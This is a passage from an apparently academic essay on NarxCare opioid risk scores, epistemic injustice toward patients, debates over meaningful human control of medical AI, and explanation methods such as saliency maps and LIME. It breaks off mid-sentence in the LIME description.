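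Oliva's objection to counting prescribers does not depend on disputed data. People see several prescribers because they move, because a doctor retires or because they have a complicated illness. Some must look for a new doctor because the authorities have suspended the old one, or because the old one dropped them over a high score. Seeing another prescriber then raises the score further, which gives the next doctor more reason to refuse them. Oliva also cites Chris Delcher and colleagues (2021), who studied the patients whom monitoring programmes are most likely to flag as "doctor shoppers" (people who collect prescriptions from several doctors) and found that 20% of them had cancer. Cancer patients routinely see several specialists.

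Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* states that patients with a well-managed chronic condition should have Narx Scores in the lower half of the range, even on an extremely high dose, if their dose is stable and they use a limited number of prescribers and pharmacies. Amirault, who had had several operations and several doctors, might not have met these conditions.

The company and its critics also disagree about how much of NarxCare is secret. Oliva and Pozzi call it a "black box", and in 2023 the company did not give KFF Health News the formula for the overdose score. It now says that its clients can see the inputs and weights, and the 2024 manual has sections on weighting, inputs and validation statistics. A person could also follow every step of a regression with ten inputs using a calculator, so it is not opaque in the way a large neural network is. Pozzi's claim that no human could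 survey the calculation therefore looks wrong for this score. Her complaint that the people concerned do not know how it works is much harder to dismiss. The clients include states, pharmacy chains and hundreds of health care facilities, but patients have no access to NarxCare and can only request the PDMP data behind it.

### What a high score is worth

Gerald Cochran and colleagues (2021) tested the narcotic score as a screening tool for opioid misuse. According to the company's press release, carried by TMCnet (2021), they used the score to divide participants into low-, moderate- and high-risk groups. They concluded that the score "could serve as a useful initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener".

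An initial screen is meant to be broad. It may wrongly flag many people, provided that somebody then examines each case and clears those who are not at risk. The press release recommends this examination, describing the thresholds as "calls-to-action" to look further into the patient's history. If the clinician skips it, a wrongly flagged patient has no other protection. The nurse practitioner whom Amirault remembers seems to have looked no further than the score.

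It is also unusually hard to tell which alarms about opioid misuse are false. Oliva describes a systematic review of fifteen publicly available algorithms for detecting misuse, many of which had no true reference standard. A later scan or biopsy can usually show which patients had cancer when they had a chest X-ray, but no equivalent test exists for opioid misuse, so the designers had to make assumptions about it. The reviewers warned of many false positives and false negatives.

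Stephanie Hooker and colleagues independently tested another opioid risk score, made by the electronic health records company Epic. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that the tool had flagged as high-risk 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, a sensitivity of about 8%. This figure does not apply to NarxCare's score, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that any such tool works before testing it.

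Even an accurate prediction would not show that refusing the drug helps. The economist Angela Kilby trained a machine-learning model on insurance claims to predict opioid use disorder. She applied it where prescribing had fallen across the board and compared how the cut affected patients with high and low scores. If the scores identified who should receive fewer opioids, the cut should have prevented more cases of the disorder among patients with high scores, but Kilby found no such correlation. Her model also tended to flag patients with complex chronic pain, who did not benefit more from the cut than anyone else.

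Oliva treats this as damning for NarxCare, which goes a little too far if NarxCare uses only dispensing records, because Kilby's model used different data. For both, though, predicting harm is still different from knowing what prevents it. NarxCare does not record whether patients do better or worse after a prescriber stops their medication, so its data cannot show whether stopping helps them.

### Why prescribers follow the score

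More than half of the states require prescribers to check the PDMP in at least some circumstances. Since October 2021, federal law has also required this of prescribers who treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. These rules don't require prescribers to follow the risk score, but in states that use NarxCare, they may see it as soon as they open the record.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, uses the same databases to look for doctors who prescribe too much. According to Oliva, these doctors can face investigation, loss of their licence, arrest and prison. KFF Health News reports the case of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, who believes data systems played a part in his prosecution. Officers raided his office in 2016, he lost his licence a year later, and prosecutors indicted him in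 2018. A jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023, but he was then still trying to get his licence back.

A doctor who believes a patient with a high score therefore takes a personal risk by prescribing. If the patient comes to harm, or an investigator reviews the doctor's prescriptions, the score is evidence that she ignored a warning. If she refuses to prescribe, the patient stays in pain and the doctor will probably never have to explain why. Oliva notes that a doctor who abandons a patient could face a negligence or discrimination claim, but the patient would have to bring it, probably while looking for someone else to treat the pain.

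Bamboo Health repeatedly states that nobody should use the scores as the sole justification for refusing medication. This advice is sensible, but it does not remove the risk to the doctor. A cautious prescriber can also satisfy it on paper, nearly always, by finding a second reason to refuse.

Gillian Leichtling and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians reported refusing opioids to new patients with worrisome PDMP profiles unless they could verify an acute condition, such as a broken bone, so a patient's own account of pain was not enough. In interviews by Christi Hildebran and colleagues, which Pozzi quotes, one clinician kept the PDMP secret from patients as far as possible and called it "a cat and mouse thing". Another would leave the room to fetch the report and then confront patients who seemed to be lying.

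These findings are about prescription records and do not show that clinicians rely on NarxCare's scores, although Pozzi uses them for that purpose. A list of twelve prescriptions from nine doctors is a fact that a patient may have to explain, whereas a score is someone's interpretation of such facts. Clinicians who defer to the record probably also defer to the score, since it appears on the same screen and is quicker to read, but a study would have to test the score's influence separately. In a survey of opioid patients that Oliva reports, more than half had felt criminalised, stigmatised or humiliated by an experience with a PDMP, and 43% reported more pain and a lower quality of life as a result. The survey covered monitoring in general, so it also does not show how much of this NarxCare's scores caused.

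A patient who thinks her score is wrong has few ways to challenge it. According to Bamboo Health, her physician cannot correct it, and she has to ask the state's programme to correct the underlying data. That would help if a pharmacy had entered someone else's prescription by mistake. But if Kathryn's record accurately showed medication that a vet had prescribed for her pets, there was no error in the data to correct, even though the conclusion drawn from them was false.

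NarxCare is still widely used. Bamboo Health says that its users include more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains. Some accounts confuse this number of states with the more than 40 states and territories that use the company to run their databases. Oliva argued that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had the power to regulate the scores but had not done so when she wrote. Critics have since petitioned the agency to take NarxCare off the market (*Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*).

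### Whether this is epistemic injustice

Kathryn's treatment was plainly bad. Whether it was also an epistemic injustice depends on how the score affected what people believed.

Pozzi argues that it was a testimonial injustice because prescribers treat the scores as markers of trustworthiness, the signs hearers use to decide whom to believe. Fricker's historical example is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England, which led people to believe a man whether or not he knew anything. Pozzi thinks a risk score is a poor marker because it rests on correlations in a population, which cannot justify a conclusion about one person unless the prescriber also considers her circumstances. She also argues that the scores tend to be higher for already disadvantaged people.

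Doctors, however, routinely use correlations about groups. A doctor who orders a test because of a patient's age is not insulting him. Pozzi's argument depends on features particular to this case: the evidence for the score is thin, the score leaves out things the patient knows about herself, and often nobody asks her about them. If the hospital had asked Kathryn about the prescriptions and listened to her explanation, the score might have done her no harm.

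A second difficulty is that prescribers may refuse patients they believe. The nurse practitioner may have fully believed that Amirault was in severe pain and still been afraid to prescribe. That would be a failure of care with a legal cause, and training him to listen without prejudice would not have changed his decision. Dropping a patient, as a gynaecologist might, because she now thinks the patient is an addict is much closer to Fricker's definition. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask prescribers what they believed as well as what they did. The philosopher Patrik Hummel asks for evidence of this general kind before anyone makes the charge.

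Pozzi replies that the injustice is structural and so does not require a prejudiced individual. She relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that an institution can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to exclude them. A patient may be able to replace a prejudiced doctor with one who is not, but the next doctor and the pharmacy will see the same score. This account describes what happened to Kathryn well, but it stretches the original concept, because prejudice is what distinguishes testimonial injustice from an honest mistake about credibility. Anyone who defends the structural version has to find the prejudice in the score's design, for example in a decision to count long distances or multiple doctors against people who cannot avoid them.

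The case for hermeneutical injustice is in Pozzi's other paper and has three conditions:

- The system has an unwarranted epistemic privilege, because it helps to fix what a shared concept means and nobody affected can correct it.
- This privilege hinders understanding and communication between patients and physicians.
- The result is a considerable disadvantage, especially for groups that already have little say in how society understands their experience.

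When the first two conditions hold, Pozzi calls the result "automated hermeneutical appropriation". She argues that society already has a good concept of addiction, but the system applies a different one, based on proxies, and everyone treats its output as if it meant the same thing. Physicians suffer from this too, because they must answer for decisions they could not make independently of the score. They are therefore badly placed to protect their patients.

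The third condition is easy to accept in Kathryn's case, and so is the part of the second about communication. The part about understanding is more doubtful. A mother with postpartum depression before the diagnosis existed could not have understood her condition even if everyone had told her all they knew. But Kathryn lacked information, and once she learned about the scores and thought of her pets, she understood her situation very well. She then had no one with the power and willingness to act on it. Pozzi might answer that "high risk" now means something that neither Kathryn nor her doctor can properly interpret. That is possible, but then better labels and an honest explanation might be enough to correct the injustice.

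### How other tools can discount testimony

Police interest makes opioid scores unusual, but the outputs of other tools can also be weighed against a patient's word. McCradden and colleagues give two invented examples from psychiatry. In one, a patient comes to an emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts and asks for help. A model predicts that the need is not urgent, partly because the patient's record contains a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the staff refer the patient back to outpatient care. In the other, a patient consents to an app monitoring their social media posts. After a day of bad news, the patient posts a joke about jumping off the balcony, and the app alerts the psychiatrist. The patient denies feeling suicidal, but the psychiatrist starts the process for a compulsory assessment.

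McCradden and colleagues see testimonial injustice in the first case and say that in the second the psychiatrist puts the model's evidence above the patient's own report. The second case is less clear, because people who intend to kill themselves sometimes deny it, which gives a psychiatrist a reason to check that has nothing to do with prejudice. The objection of Kious and colleagues carries weight here. The psychiatrist could still have read the post and asked about it before starting a legal process.

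Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, discusses concepts that patients have developed and medicine ignores. Dotson called this contributory injustice. It differs from Fricker's hermeneutical injustice because the concept exists, but those with more power choose not to use it. Hardalupas's example is Long COVID. Early in the pandemic, doctors did not expect COVID-19 symptoms to last for months, so patients catalogued their own and published a report that defined the condition. Some doctors dismissed this work as anecdote before medical journals took it up.

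Hardalupas argues that software makes such dismissal more likely through "epistemic calcification", the hardening of one way of understanding a problem. To train a tool to diagnose skin conditions, a developer first has to choose a list of conditions, which people then use to label images. The tool can return only conditions on that list. Because it works from images, it also encourages the idea that images are enough for a diagnosis, although the texture of the skin and what the patient feels may matter too. A tool built on the symptom categories of early 2020 would have had no category for Long COVID, even if many patients had described it.

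Diagnostic manuals and paper forms also make concepts harder to change, as Hardalupas recognises in discussing census categories, and a developer can retrain a model with new labels. The question is how long retraining takes and who can demand it. A doctor who reads the patients' report can change her mind the same day, whereas a hospital that has built its referrals around a tool may need a new version from the developer. Hardalupas gives reasons to expect such delays but does not measure them. Christian Herzog, whose work she discusses, makes the related argument that unexplained outputs can sometimes exclude patients' ways of understanding themselves, because patients and clinicians cannot see which concepts an output depends on.

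Tools that write up consultations could discount testimony less visibly. They condense what a patient says into a short note in medical language, and may drop a detail or replace the patient's words. "It only hurts when I'm alone with him" could become "intermittent pain". The clinician who heard the original sentence can restore it if she reads the note carefully, but the next clinician has only the note. A hospital could measure how often this happens by comparing recordings of consultations with the notes, and by asking patients whether the notes record what they meant.

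## Does control over medical AI require epistemic justice?

A clinician who reads only "intermittent pain" in the notes cannot respond to the danger that the patient described in other words. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue from such failures that meaningful human control over medical AI requires epistemic justice. In their view, people control an AI system only if it responds to their reasons, so whatever stops patients and clinicians from conveying their reasons weakens their control. Patrik Hummel, who commented on an earlier version of their paper and shares many of their concerns, challenges this conclusion in *Privilege Under Review* (2026).

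### The argument step by step

1. People have meaningful control over a medical AI system only if the people and machines around it together track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, who include patients and clinicians.
2. They can track only reasons that are available to them.
3. Epistemic injustice keeps some of these reasons from becoming available.
4. Epistemic injustice therefore undermines meaningful human control.
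5. Epistemic injustice typically depends on social structures of power.
6. Anyone who wants to protect control over medical AI must therefore address those structures.

"Reasons" covers both facts and values. Kathryn knew that some of the prescriptions were for her pets, a fact that gives reason to doubt her risk score. A patient's willingness to accept side effects for a night's sleep is a preference, which a doctor also needs to know.

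The second premise is hard to deny, since a GP cannot act on a symptom nobody has mentioned. The third is true in many cases but not all. A prejudiced doctor might disbelieve a woman's account of her cough and still order a scan, because a protocol requires one for every smoker over 50 who reports a cough. The doctor has wronged her as a knower, but she still gets the appropriate scan.

### How patients' reasons get lost

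Pozzi and Santoni de Sio support the third premise with NarxCare's opioid scores. They describe three mechanisms, which they expect to overlap in practice.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call the first the objectification constraint. Staff take from the patient only what they can extract without her active help, such as scans, blood tests and pharmacy records. A risk score encourages this if staff use it in place of her account. According to them, the hospital discharged Kathryn without giving her a chance to explain. Her explanation was not in the data, so neither the software nor the staff could respond to it. Better training data would not have helped, because some facts can inform a medical decision only if the patient states them.

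The capacity constraint works through the patient's confidence. After several clinicians have dismissed her, she may start to doubt that she has anything useful to tell them, and eventually lose some of her ability to take part in a consultation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this to Iris Marion Young's argument in *Throwing Like a Girl* (1980) that girls throw differently because they have absorbed expectations about how girls should move, not because of their anatomy. When a better doctor later asks the patient an open question, her answer may give the doctor little to act on.

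Under the self-silencing constraint, the patient could explain herself but decides not to. Dotson calls this testimonial smothering. The patient confirms or denies the symptoms on the doctor's list and leaves out the rest because she expects a doctor with a score on the screen to find no use for it. Even a doctor who is willing to listen may never learn that she left something out.

A hospital could reduce objectification by requiring staff to ask the patient about a high score before acting on it. This would be less help to a patient who has lost confidence, and little help to one who thinks an honest answer will count against her.

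The evidence for the three mechanisms is uneven. Kathryn's story illustrates objectification. For the other two, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio rely mainly on plausibility, supported by interviews in which clinicians described hiding prescription records from patients or breaking off communication. The evidence of self-silencing in pain clinics generally is more direct. *A reply to “Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare”* (Byrne, Carel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on patients with chronic pain who take great care to appear credible or withhold information. That research does not show whether a risk score makes self-silencing worse.

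### Clinicians who keep quiet

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that NarxCare can silence doctors as well. They quote clinicians who worry about what happens "if our best judgment conflicts with fear of criminal liability". Liability normally gives a doctor a reason to take responsibility for her decisions, but here it discourages her from doing so, because she is safest if she follows the NarxCare score and keeps her own opinion to herself.

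Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare medical AI to the assembly line, which let managers control the pace of factory work through machinery. Hospital managers can likewise steer doctors through software bought to save money. The doctors, though, mainly lose the ability to make their expertise count, rather than their privacy or other rights as employees.

This important extension of the argument fits the usual definition of testimonial injustice badly. A doctor who refuses to write a prescription because she fears prosecution has not faced prejudice, and her employer may think highly of her judgement, but the system still fails to track her reasons. So the argument seems to need only the claim that relevant reasons get lost, whether through injustice, fear, lack of time or a badly designed form.

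### Why an invitation to take part may not help

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think that involving patients and clinicians in designing and choosing the tools is an insufficient remedy, even if the designers invite everyone affected and do not want to exclude anybody. Some people will still silence themselves, and others will speak in terms that do not match the designers' technical language or view of the problem. Suppose a developer asks patients which warning colour they prefer for a high opioid score, and a patient replies that pharmacies should not see a score at all. The developer may record this as off topic.

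The "design justice" movement calls this kind of participation "extractive", because designers collect people's views and use them for purposes the designers have already chosen. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want patients and professionals to have more power over whether a tool is developed and introduced, and how people use it. They also call for public research programmes and for regulation of large technology companies. They leave concrete proposals to later research, so a hospital manager who agreed with them would still lack specific steps to take.

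The fifth step of their argument also does not fully support the sixth. Even if an injustice has deep social causes, people may be able to prevent its effects without removing those causes. Byrne and colleagues describe Martha's Rule, an English patient safety measure named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at the age of 13. It gives patients, families and carers the right to request a rapid review if they fear that a patient is getting worse and staff are not responding. The rule left the hierarchy of hospitals largely as it was, but it gave families a way to have their knowledge considered. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio could answer, correctly, that a new right is itself a small shift in power, but it falls far short of the "radical rethinking" of research and innovation that they call for.

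### Condition or enabler

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio acknowledge several limits. They discuss one tool in detail, from a field in which doctors face unusual legal pressure, and expect the lessons to apply elsewhere. They also set aside the tracing condition, so a hospital could do everything they ask, and listen to every patient and doctor, without employing anyone who understood the tool and accepted responsibility for it.

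They also concede that patients' testimony may matter less in radiology, where extracting data from a passive patient seems unproblematic. That is reasonable for the software that marks an X-ray, but it should not extend to the decision about what to do next. For the man with the cough, the best reason for a CT scan was a symptom only he could report.

Their wording is also a problem, because they call epistemic justice a "condition" for control in their title but a "precondition" or an "important enabler" elsewhere. If it were strictly necessary, any injustice would mean that control was missing, and the woman who got her scan from a prejudiced doctor would be a counterexample. If it is an enabler, injustice makes control less likely or less complete. The three mechanisms support this weaker claim, which is still strong enough to matter to a hospital.

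### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel objects that someone's testimony can count for little without this being an injustice. Like Kious and colleagues, he expects anyone who alleges injustice to show how much credibility the speaker deserved.

He draws on two other philosophers. David Coady observes that people can be ignorant through no fault of their own, for example because society denied them an education. Their ignorance is then unjust, but it may still be right not to rely on what they say about the matter. Morten Fibieger Byskov holds that someone can suffer injustice as a knower only if they have relevant knowledge. Airline passengers have a strong interest in a safe flight, but this does not entitle them to tell the pilot how to fly.

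The comparison with passengers is only partly helpful. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still report smoke coming from the wing, which the pilot may not know about. Patients are often in this position. Kathryn, for example, was not an expert on addiction, but she knew who had taken the pills.

Hummel also points out that automation bias is not prejudice. Fricker understands prejudice as a judgement that resists counterevidence because the person making it is emotionally invested in it, and she is most concerned with prejudice against people as members of a social group. A doctor who trusts software too much might discount what any patient said, whatever the patient's race, sex or illness. This would be a mistake, perhaps a dangerous one, but not clearly an epistemic injustice. This is an objection to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, who cite research on automation bias as a reason to expect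 AI to spread objectification.

Hummel's objection weakens their conclusion about control less. If a doctor ignores a patient's correct explanation, the system fails to respond to it, whether the cause is prejudice or too much faith in a number. The objection shows that some of these losses of control are not injustices.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Training doctors to recognise their prejudices will not help much if the problem is the screen's layout. To separate the two causes, researchers could show clinicians the same account of pain from patients of different races, with and without a high risk score. If the score reduced every patient's credibility equally, automation bias would be the better explanation, but a larger reduction for Black patients would be evidence of prejudice.

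Hummel thinks that unsupported accusations of epistemic injustice may weaken the term for cases that clearly deserve it, and may discourage hospitals from using a tool that would help patients. Such accusations also give designers no idea what to change.

### Replies to the demand for evidence

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do not appear to have answered Hummel in print, but there have been replies in a similar dispute about medicine in general. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, criticised the field for relying on case studies and theory, and asked for large quantitative studies using a validated measure. In reply, Byrne and colleagues accept that there are few systematic studies of how common epistemic injustice is in healthcare, but reject the idea that other research should wait for them.

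In one disputed case, a woman having stitches after giving birth cries out in pain and asks for anaesthetic. The doctor says it is nearly over and carries on. Nielsen and colleagues think the doctor probably judged this to be in her interest. Byrne and colleagues reply that the doctor may sincerely believe that and still be acting on an unconscious assumption that women exaggerate pain after childbirth. The assumption could also have shaped the standard procedure, which the doctor could follow without sharing the assumption. Both explanations fit the facts, so the case does not settle the dispute.

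Byrne and colleagues have better evidence from research on stigma, which has found that many doctors hold prejudices about people with certain illnesses. In one questionnaire, for example, clinicians say whether they would attribute a physical complaint such as chest pain to a patient's mental illness. These findings make it likely that prejudice affects some decisions, but not that it explains any particular one. Byrne and colleagues also report a Norwegian survey in which patients who said they had experienced epistemic injustice were more often lonely and depressed. A survey of patients can show how many feel disbelieved, but it can't establish how often clinicians were wrong to doubt them.

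Muldtofte, Færge and colleagues, in *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, likewise defend using several research methods. There is less research on AI specifically. *Cautious optimism* identifies epistemic injustice as a harm in comments gathered from members of the public about medical AI, which is evidence of concern but not of how often the harm happens. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) proposes numerical indices that treat epistemic injustice as a deficit in some epistemic good, and tests them in a simulation. Applying such an index to credibility in a clinic would first require someone to decide how much credibility each group of patients deserves, which would raise Hummel's question again.

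### Whether justice comes first

Hummel's other objection grants that an injustice has occurred. A framework that asks whether a system responds to human reasons must consider all the relevant reasons, and epistemic justice is only one of them. Medical ethicists commonly work with four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. They reach a judgement through reflective equilibrium, adjusting the principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two fit together. No principle always takes priority. For example, when a competent patient near the end of life refuses chemotherapy, her autonomy outweighs the good the treatment might do.

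Hummel argues that, in the same way, the benefit to patients could sometimes outweigh an epistemic injustice. A system could then be under meaningful human control even though it wrongs someone as a knower. He concludes that the link between control and epistemic justice is "contingent, not inherent or conceptual".

A good answer available to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio is that people can weigh only the reasons they have heard. If a hospital committee decides that fewer opioid prescriptions are worth some extra pain, but no pain patient has been able to tell it what the pain is like, the committee has not given the pain its proper weight. Epistemic justice therefore affects the quality of the weighing, as well as being one of the things to weigh. It is still not an absolute requirement, because a committee may hear enough from some patients to decide well even if it treats others unfairly.

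Others doubt that the conflict arises as often as Hummel's examples suggest. Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, discusses practitioners who challenge or reinterpret a patient's report of her feelings or concerns before engaging with her about it. She regards this as both unfair and bad medicine. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want to stop treating ethical principles as rivals. They propose that patients act as "fellow workers" who help interpret an AI output. Hummel agrees that everyone in the debate wants good care, but he considers it an open question how often injustice gets in the way of it.

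### Defining a problem and solving it

To make the dispute easier to settle, Hummel separates defining a medical problem from asking whether a tool helps to solve it. People define the problem first, by deciding what counts as a disease, which outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable.

Epistemic injustice can affect the first activity when some people have no say in it, and AI can add to the difficulty. For instance, a monitoring programme reduces opioid prescriptions, and people begin to treat fewer prescriptions as the goal, although the original goal was healthier patients. The important question is whether the people affected can still contest and revise the definition. For the second activity, Hummel would ask whether the tool or the judgement it replaces is more accurate, and which leads to better care.

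On this second test, Hummel agrees that NarxCare is a real case of epistemic injustice. Critics say that it lacks sufficient evidence for such wide use and inflates the scores of marginalised patients. He also cites a study by Cochran and colleagues that compared the narcotic score with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. The patients whom the score wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain, so its errors fell disproportionately on people with a strong need for treatment. The questionnaire asks people about their own substance use, so the researchers found these errors by taking patients' word for it, which prescribers who see a high score may not do.

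Hummel's finding of injustice goes further than his own standard permits. He infers the injustice from the score's inaccuracy, its unequal errors and the pressure on doctors to use it. This establishes that patients deserved more credibility than they received, but not that prejudice was the cause. Elsewhere he requires evidence of prejudice or of some other feature that makes a credibility deficit unjust. He could count the unequal errors as such a feature, but that would bring him close to the structural account that Pozzi defends.

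The two activities are also hard to separate for opioid misuse. Without an independent test for misuse, a score can look accurate because its evaluators shared its designers' assumptions.

Hummel concedes something similar about evidence. Fibromyalgia characteristically involves complaints that the established tests do not explain, so someone who accepts only test results will never find that these patients deserved to be believed. Demanding evidence of epistemic injustice can therefore be an epistemic injustice itself, if the accepted kinds of evidence leave out what some patients know. Since nobody can do without evidence, Hummel proposes widening the notion of evidence and treating it as provisional.

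Byrne and colleagues give an example of how medicine's idea of relevance can change. A doctor once offered "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts" as a typical irrelevant remark. But leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel, and some people have a nickel allergy that makes their joints hurt when they eat it. The condition mainly affects women, and Byrne and colleagues suspect sexism partly explains why medicine knows so little about such conditions. A doctor who ignored the remark might be following her training correctly, and the fault would lie in what medicine had failed to study.

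### A score that beats patient and clinician

Hummel also imagines a tool that, unlike NarxCare, predicts the risk of addiction so accurately that people begin to ignore patients and clinicians as sources of knowledge. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients ask for opioids, and 50 of them would become addicted if they received the drugs.

| Who predicts addiction | Correctly flagged (of 50) | Wrongly flagged (of 950) |
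|---|---|---|
| Patient and clinician together | 30 | 100 |
| Risk score | 45 | 50 |

The score is better in both respects. Suppose also that independent researchers have confirmed this and found that the score works equally well for every group of patients.

If a patient with a high score insists that she will not become addicted, her doctor can reasonably trust the score more. Hummel suggests that there may be no injustice in this, because the patient lacks relevant knowledge. He adds that people can give human judgement too much authority as well as too little. Pozzi need not disagree. In a blog post, Pozzi (2024) accepted that a physician who disregards an AI recommendation may not find a better option, and asked for systems that can take in new information from patients.

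But a score can be more accurate than the patient and the clinician without making what they know redundant. Of the 95 patients it flags, 50 would never become addicted. Suppose the doctor asks all 95 about their records, and 20 of those 50 have an explanation like Kathryn's. So do three of the 45 who would become addicted, though in their case it is misleading. If the doctor believes all 23, the false alarms fall from 50 to 30 and the correct flags from 45 to 42. The patients knew something that the score had missed, but whether the overall result is better depends on how bad untreated pain is compared with addiction.

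Their testimony would be redundant only if it made no difference to the probability of addiction among patients with the same score:

P(addiction | score, testimony) = P(addiction | score)

Researchers could test this, and the result would indicate whether patients met Byskov's condition of having relevant knowledge. Comparing the score with unaided judgement, as in the table, cannot show whether they met it.

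Even if the patient's testimony proved redundant, it would be redundant only for predicting addiction. The score does not measure her pain or how much risk she would accept for relief, and it gives no reason to doubt her honesty about other things. Pozzi (2023), in *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, denied that an algorithm should decide how credible a patient's testimony is at all. Hummel, too, would limit a tool's authority to the narrow task researchers have validated it for.

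Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, question whether an AI tool should count as an authority. They adopt Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's opinion gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. In their invented example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI tool that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. The doctor could treat the output as one more piece of evidence and settle on a short course of treatment. Pozzi and colleagues add that control based on responsiveness to reasons requires a clinician to override a tool only when its output conflicts with relevant moral reasons of the people affected, not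 every time the clinician disagrees with it.

The tool in their example is no more accurate than the clinicians, so the example does not cover a tool that outperforms them. But the point about the patient's worry holds at any level of accuracy, because the doctor learns from it how much a bleed would matter to this patient, which is separate from how likely a bleed is.

The two sides really disagree only when a hospital ignores a relevant reason and patients still do better on average. Suppose the hospital with the accurate score stops discussing it with patients, because patients too often talk doctors into prescribing. Addiction falls, but a few patients dying of cancer, who would gladly accept the risk, go without adequate pain relief. This policy could be justified on balance under Hummel's framework. On Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's account, the hospital has failed to track these patients'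 reasons. Both judgements can be correct, since the best available policy can still leave some people without control over their care. But this policy would not be the best available if the hospital could ask the dying patients what they want and keep nearly all of the reduction in addiction.

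## What clinicians need to understand about an output

In the imagined hospital with the accurate addiction score, doctors could trust the score without knowing how it worked, because independent researchers had checked how often it was right. Many writers on medical AI think a clinician in this position understands too little to be in control, and American regulators have tried, not very consistently, to make developers tell clinicians more.

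### Mechanism, grounds and reliability

A clinician could know three different things about a tool:

- The mechanism is how the software turns any input into an output.
- The grounds are the features of this patient's data that led to this output.
- The reliability is how often such outputs are right for patients like this one.

A clinician can know one of these without the others. Someone who had the weights for NarxCare's overdose score could work out exactly how it produced a patient's number and still not know how many people with that number come to harm. The reverse is usually true of X-ray software. Maiter's team could measure the sensitivity of seven commercial tools without following the computation inside any of them.

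Theories of meaningful human control mostly require knowledge of how reliable a system is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and a head of imaging can learn much of that from test results. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want physicians themselves to understand the tool. Omeljančiuk and colleagues require explainable outputs, which means clinicians need access to the grounds for them. None of these theories requires a clinician to follow the mechanism in detail.

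The grounds for an output can also matter for tracking, because tracking extends to circumstances that no test has covered. For example, when researchers looked at which parts of the pictures had led to the wolf and husky classifier's outputs, they could see that it relied on snow.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some critics hold that nobody can use an opaque tool responsibly. Mishra sets out their reasons in *Black-box AI in Medicine* before rejecting them. A doctor who can't see why a model made a recommendation may not know how far to rely on it, and can't discuss the reasons with the patient. She also can't see which values shape its recommendations, and if the patient comes to harm, it may be hard to decide who was responsible. The opacity comes mainly from complexity rather than secrecy. A deep-learning model passes data through many layers of calculation and combines far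 more variables than a person can keep track of, so publishing the code would not make it intelligible.

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models simple enough to follow, such as decision trees. She disputed the common assumption that such models are less accurate.

Alex John London (2019) and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue the opposite, that tested reliability is enough. Medicine already works this way with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were justified because they had good evidence that it worked.

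Mishra adds that insisting on a simple model may leave patients worse off. The most sensitive tool in Maiter's comparison found 56 of 72 cancers. If a fully intelligible tool with the same number of false alarms found only 50, six people would be diagnosed later so that radiologists could follow the tool's reasoning. Mishra concedes that the existence of such a trade-off is still disputed, but expects it to grow, because simple models depend on human understanding of a disease, which improves more slowly than computing power.

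The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas an AI tool may behave differently after an update, on another scanner or with a new threshold. Regulators also usually require trials in patients before a drug goes on sale, but many AI tools reach hospitals with much less evidence. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) cites a study by Fehr and colleagues, which found that public documentation for radiology software approved for sale in Europe often lacked information on training data and the limits of use.

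Defenders of opaque tools can accept all of this and argue that it calls for better tests, repeated after every update, and that explaining each output would not replace those tests. But this defence applies only to tools that have been properly tested, and many tools in use have not been.

It is harder to say what exactly a tool is reliable at. *From ethics to epistemology and back again* (Pozzi and Durán, 2024) describes an imagined tool that correctly diagnoses a melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may require a blood transfusion, but this patient refuses transfusions on principle. Chemotherapy is therefore not the best treatment for this patient, even though the doctor is right to believe that it is the best one biologically.

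The doctor could reject the recommendation, but Pozzi and Durán argue that this leaves the patient without a treatment, and that a doctor who has come to depend on the tool may not have another plan ready. They want the tool to take the patient's values into account and make a new recommendation, perhaps surgery. That would be useful, but the doctor in this example needed to know that the first recommendation addressed a narrower question than the one she had to decide. The example does not show that she needed a better explanation.

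### How software produces an explanation

Explanations of opaque models usually come from a second calculation. For one common type of heat map, the software measures how much the model's score *f* for an image *x* would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

importance of pixel *i* = |∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ|

It then colours the most important pixels. The resulting maps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the results.

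A list of features can come from a method called LIME. The software makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores:

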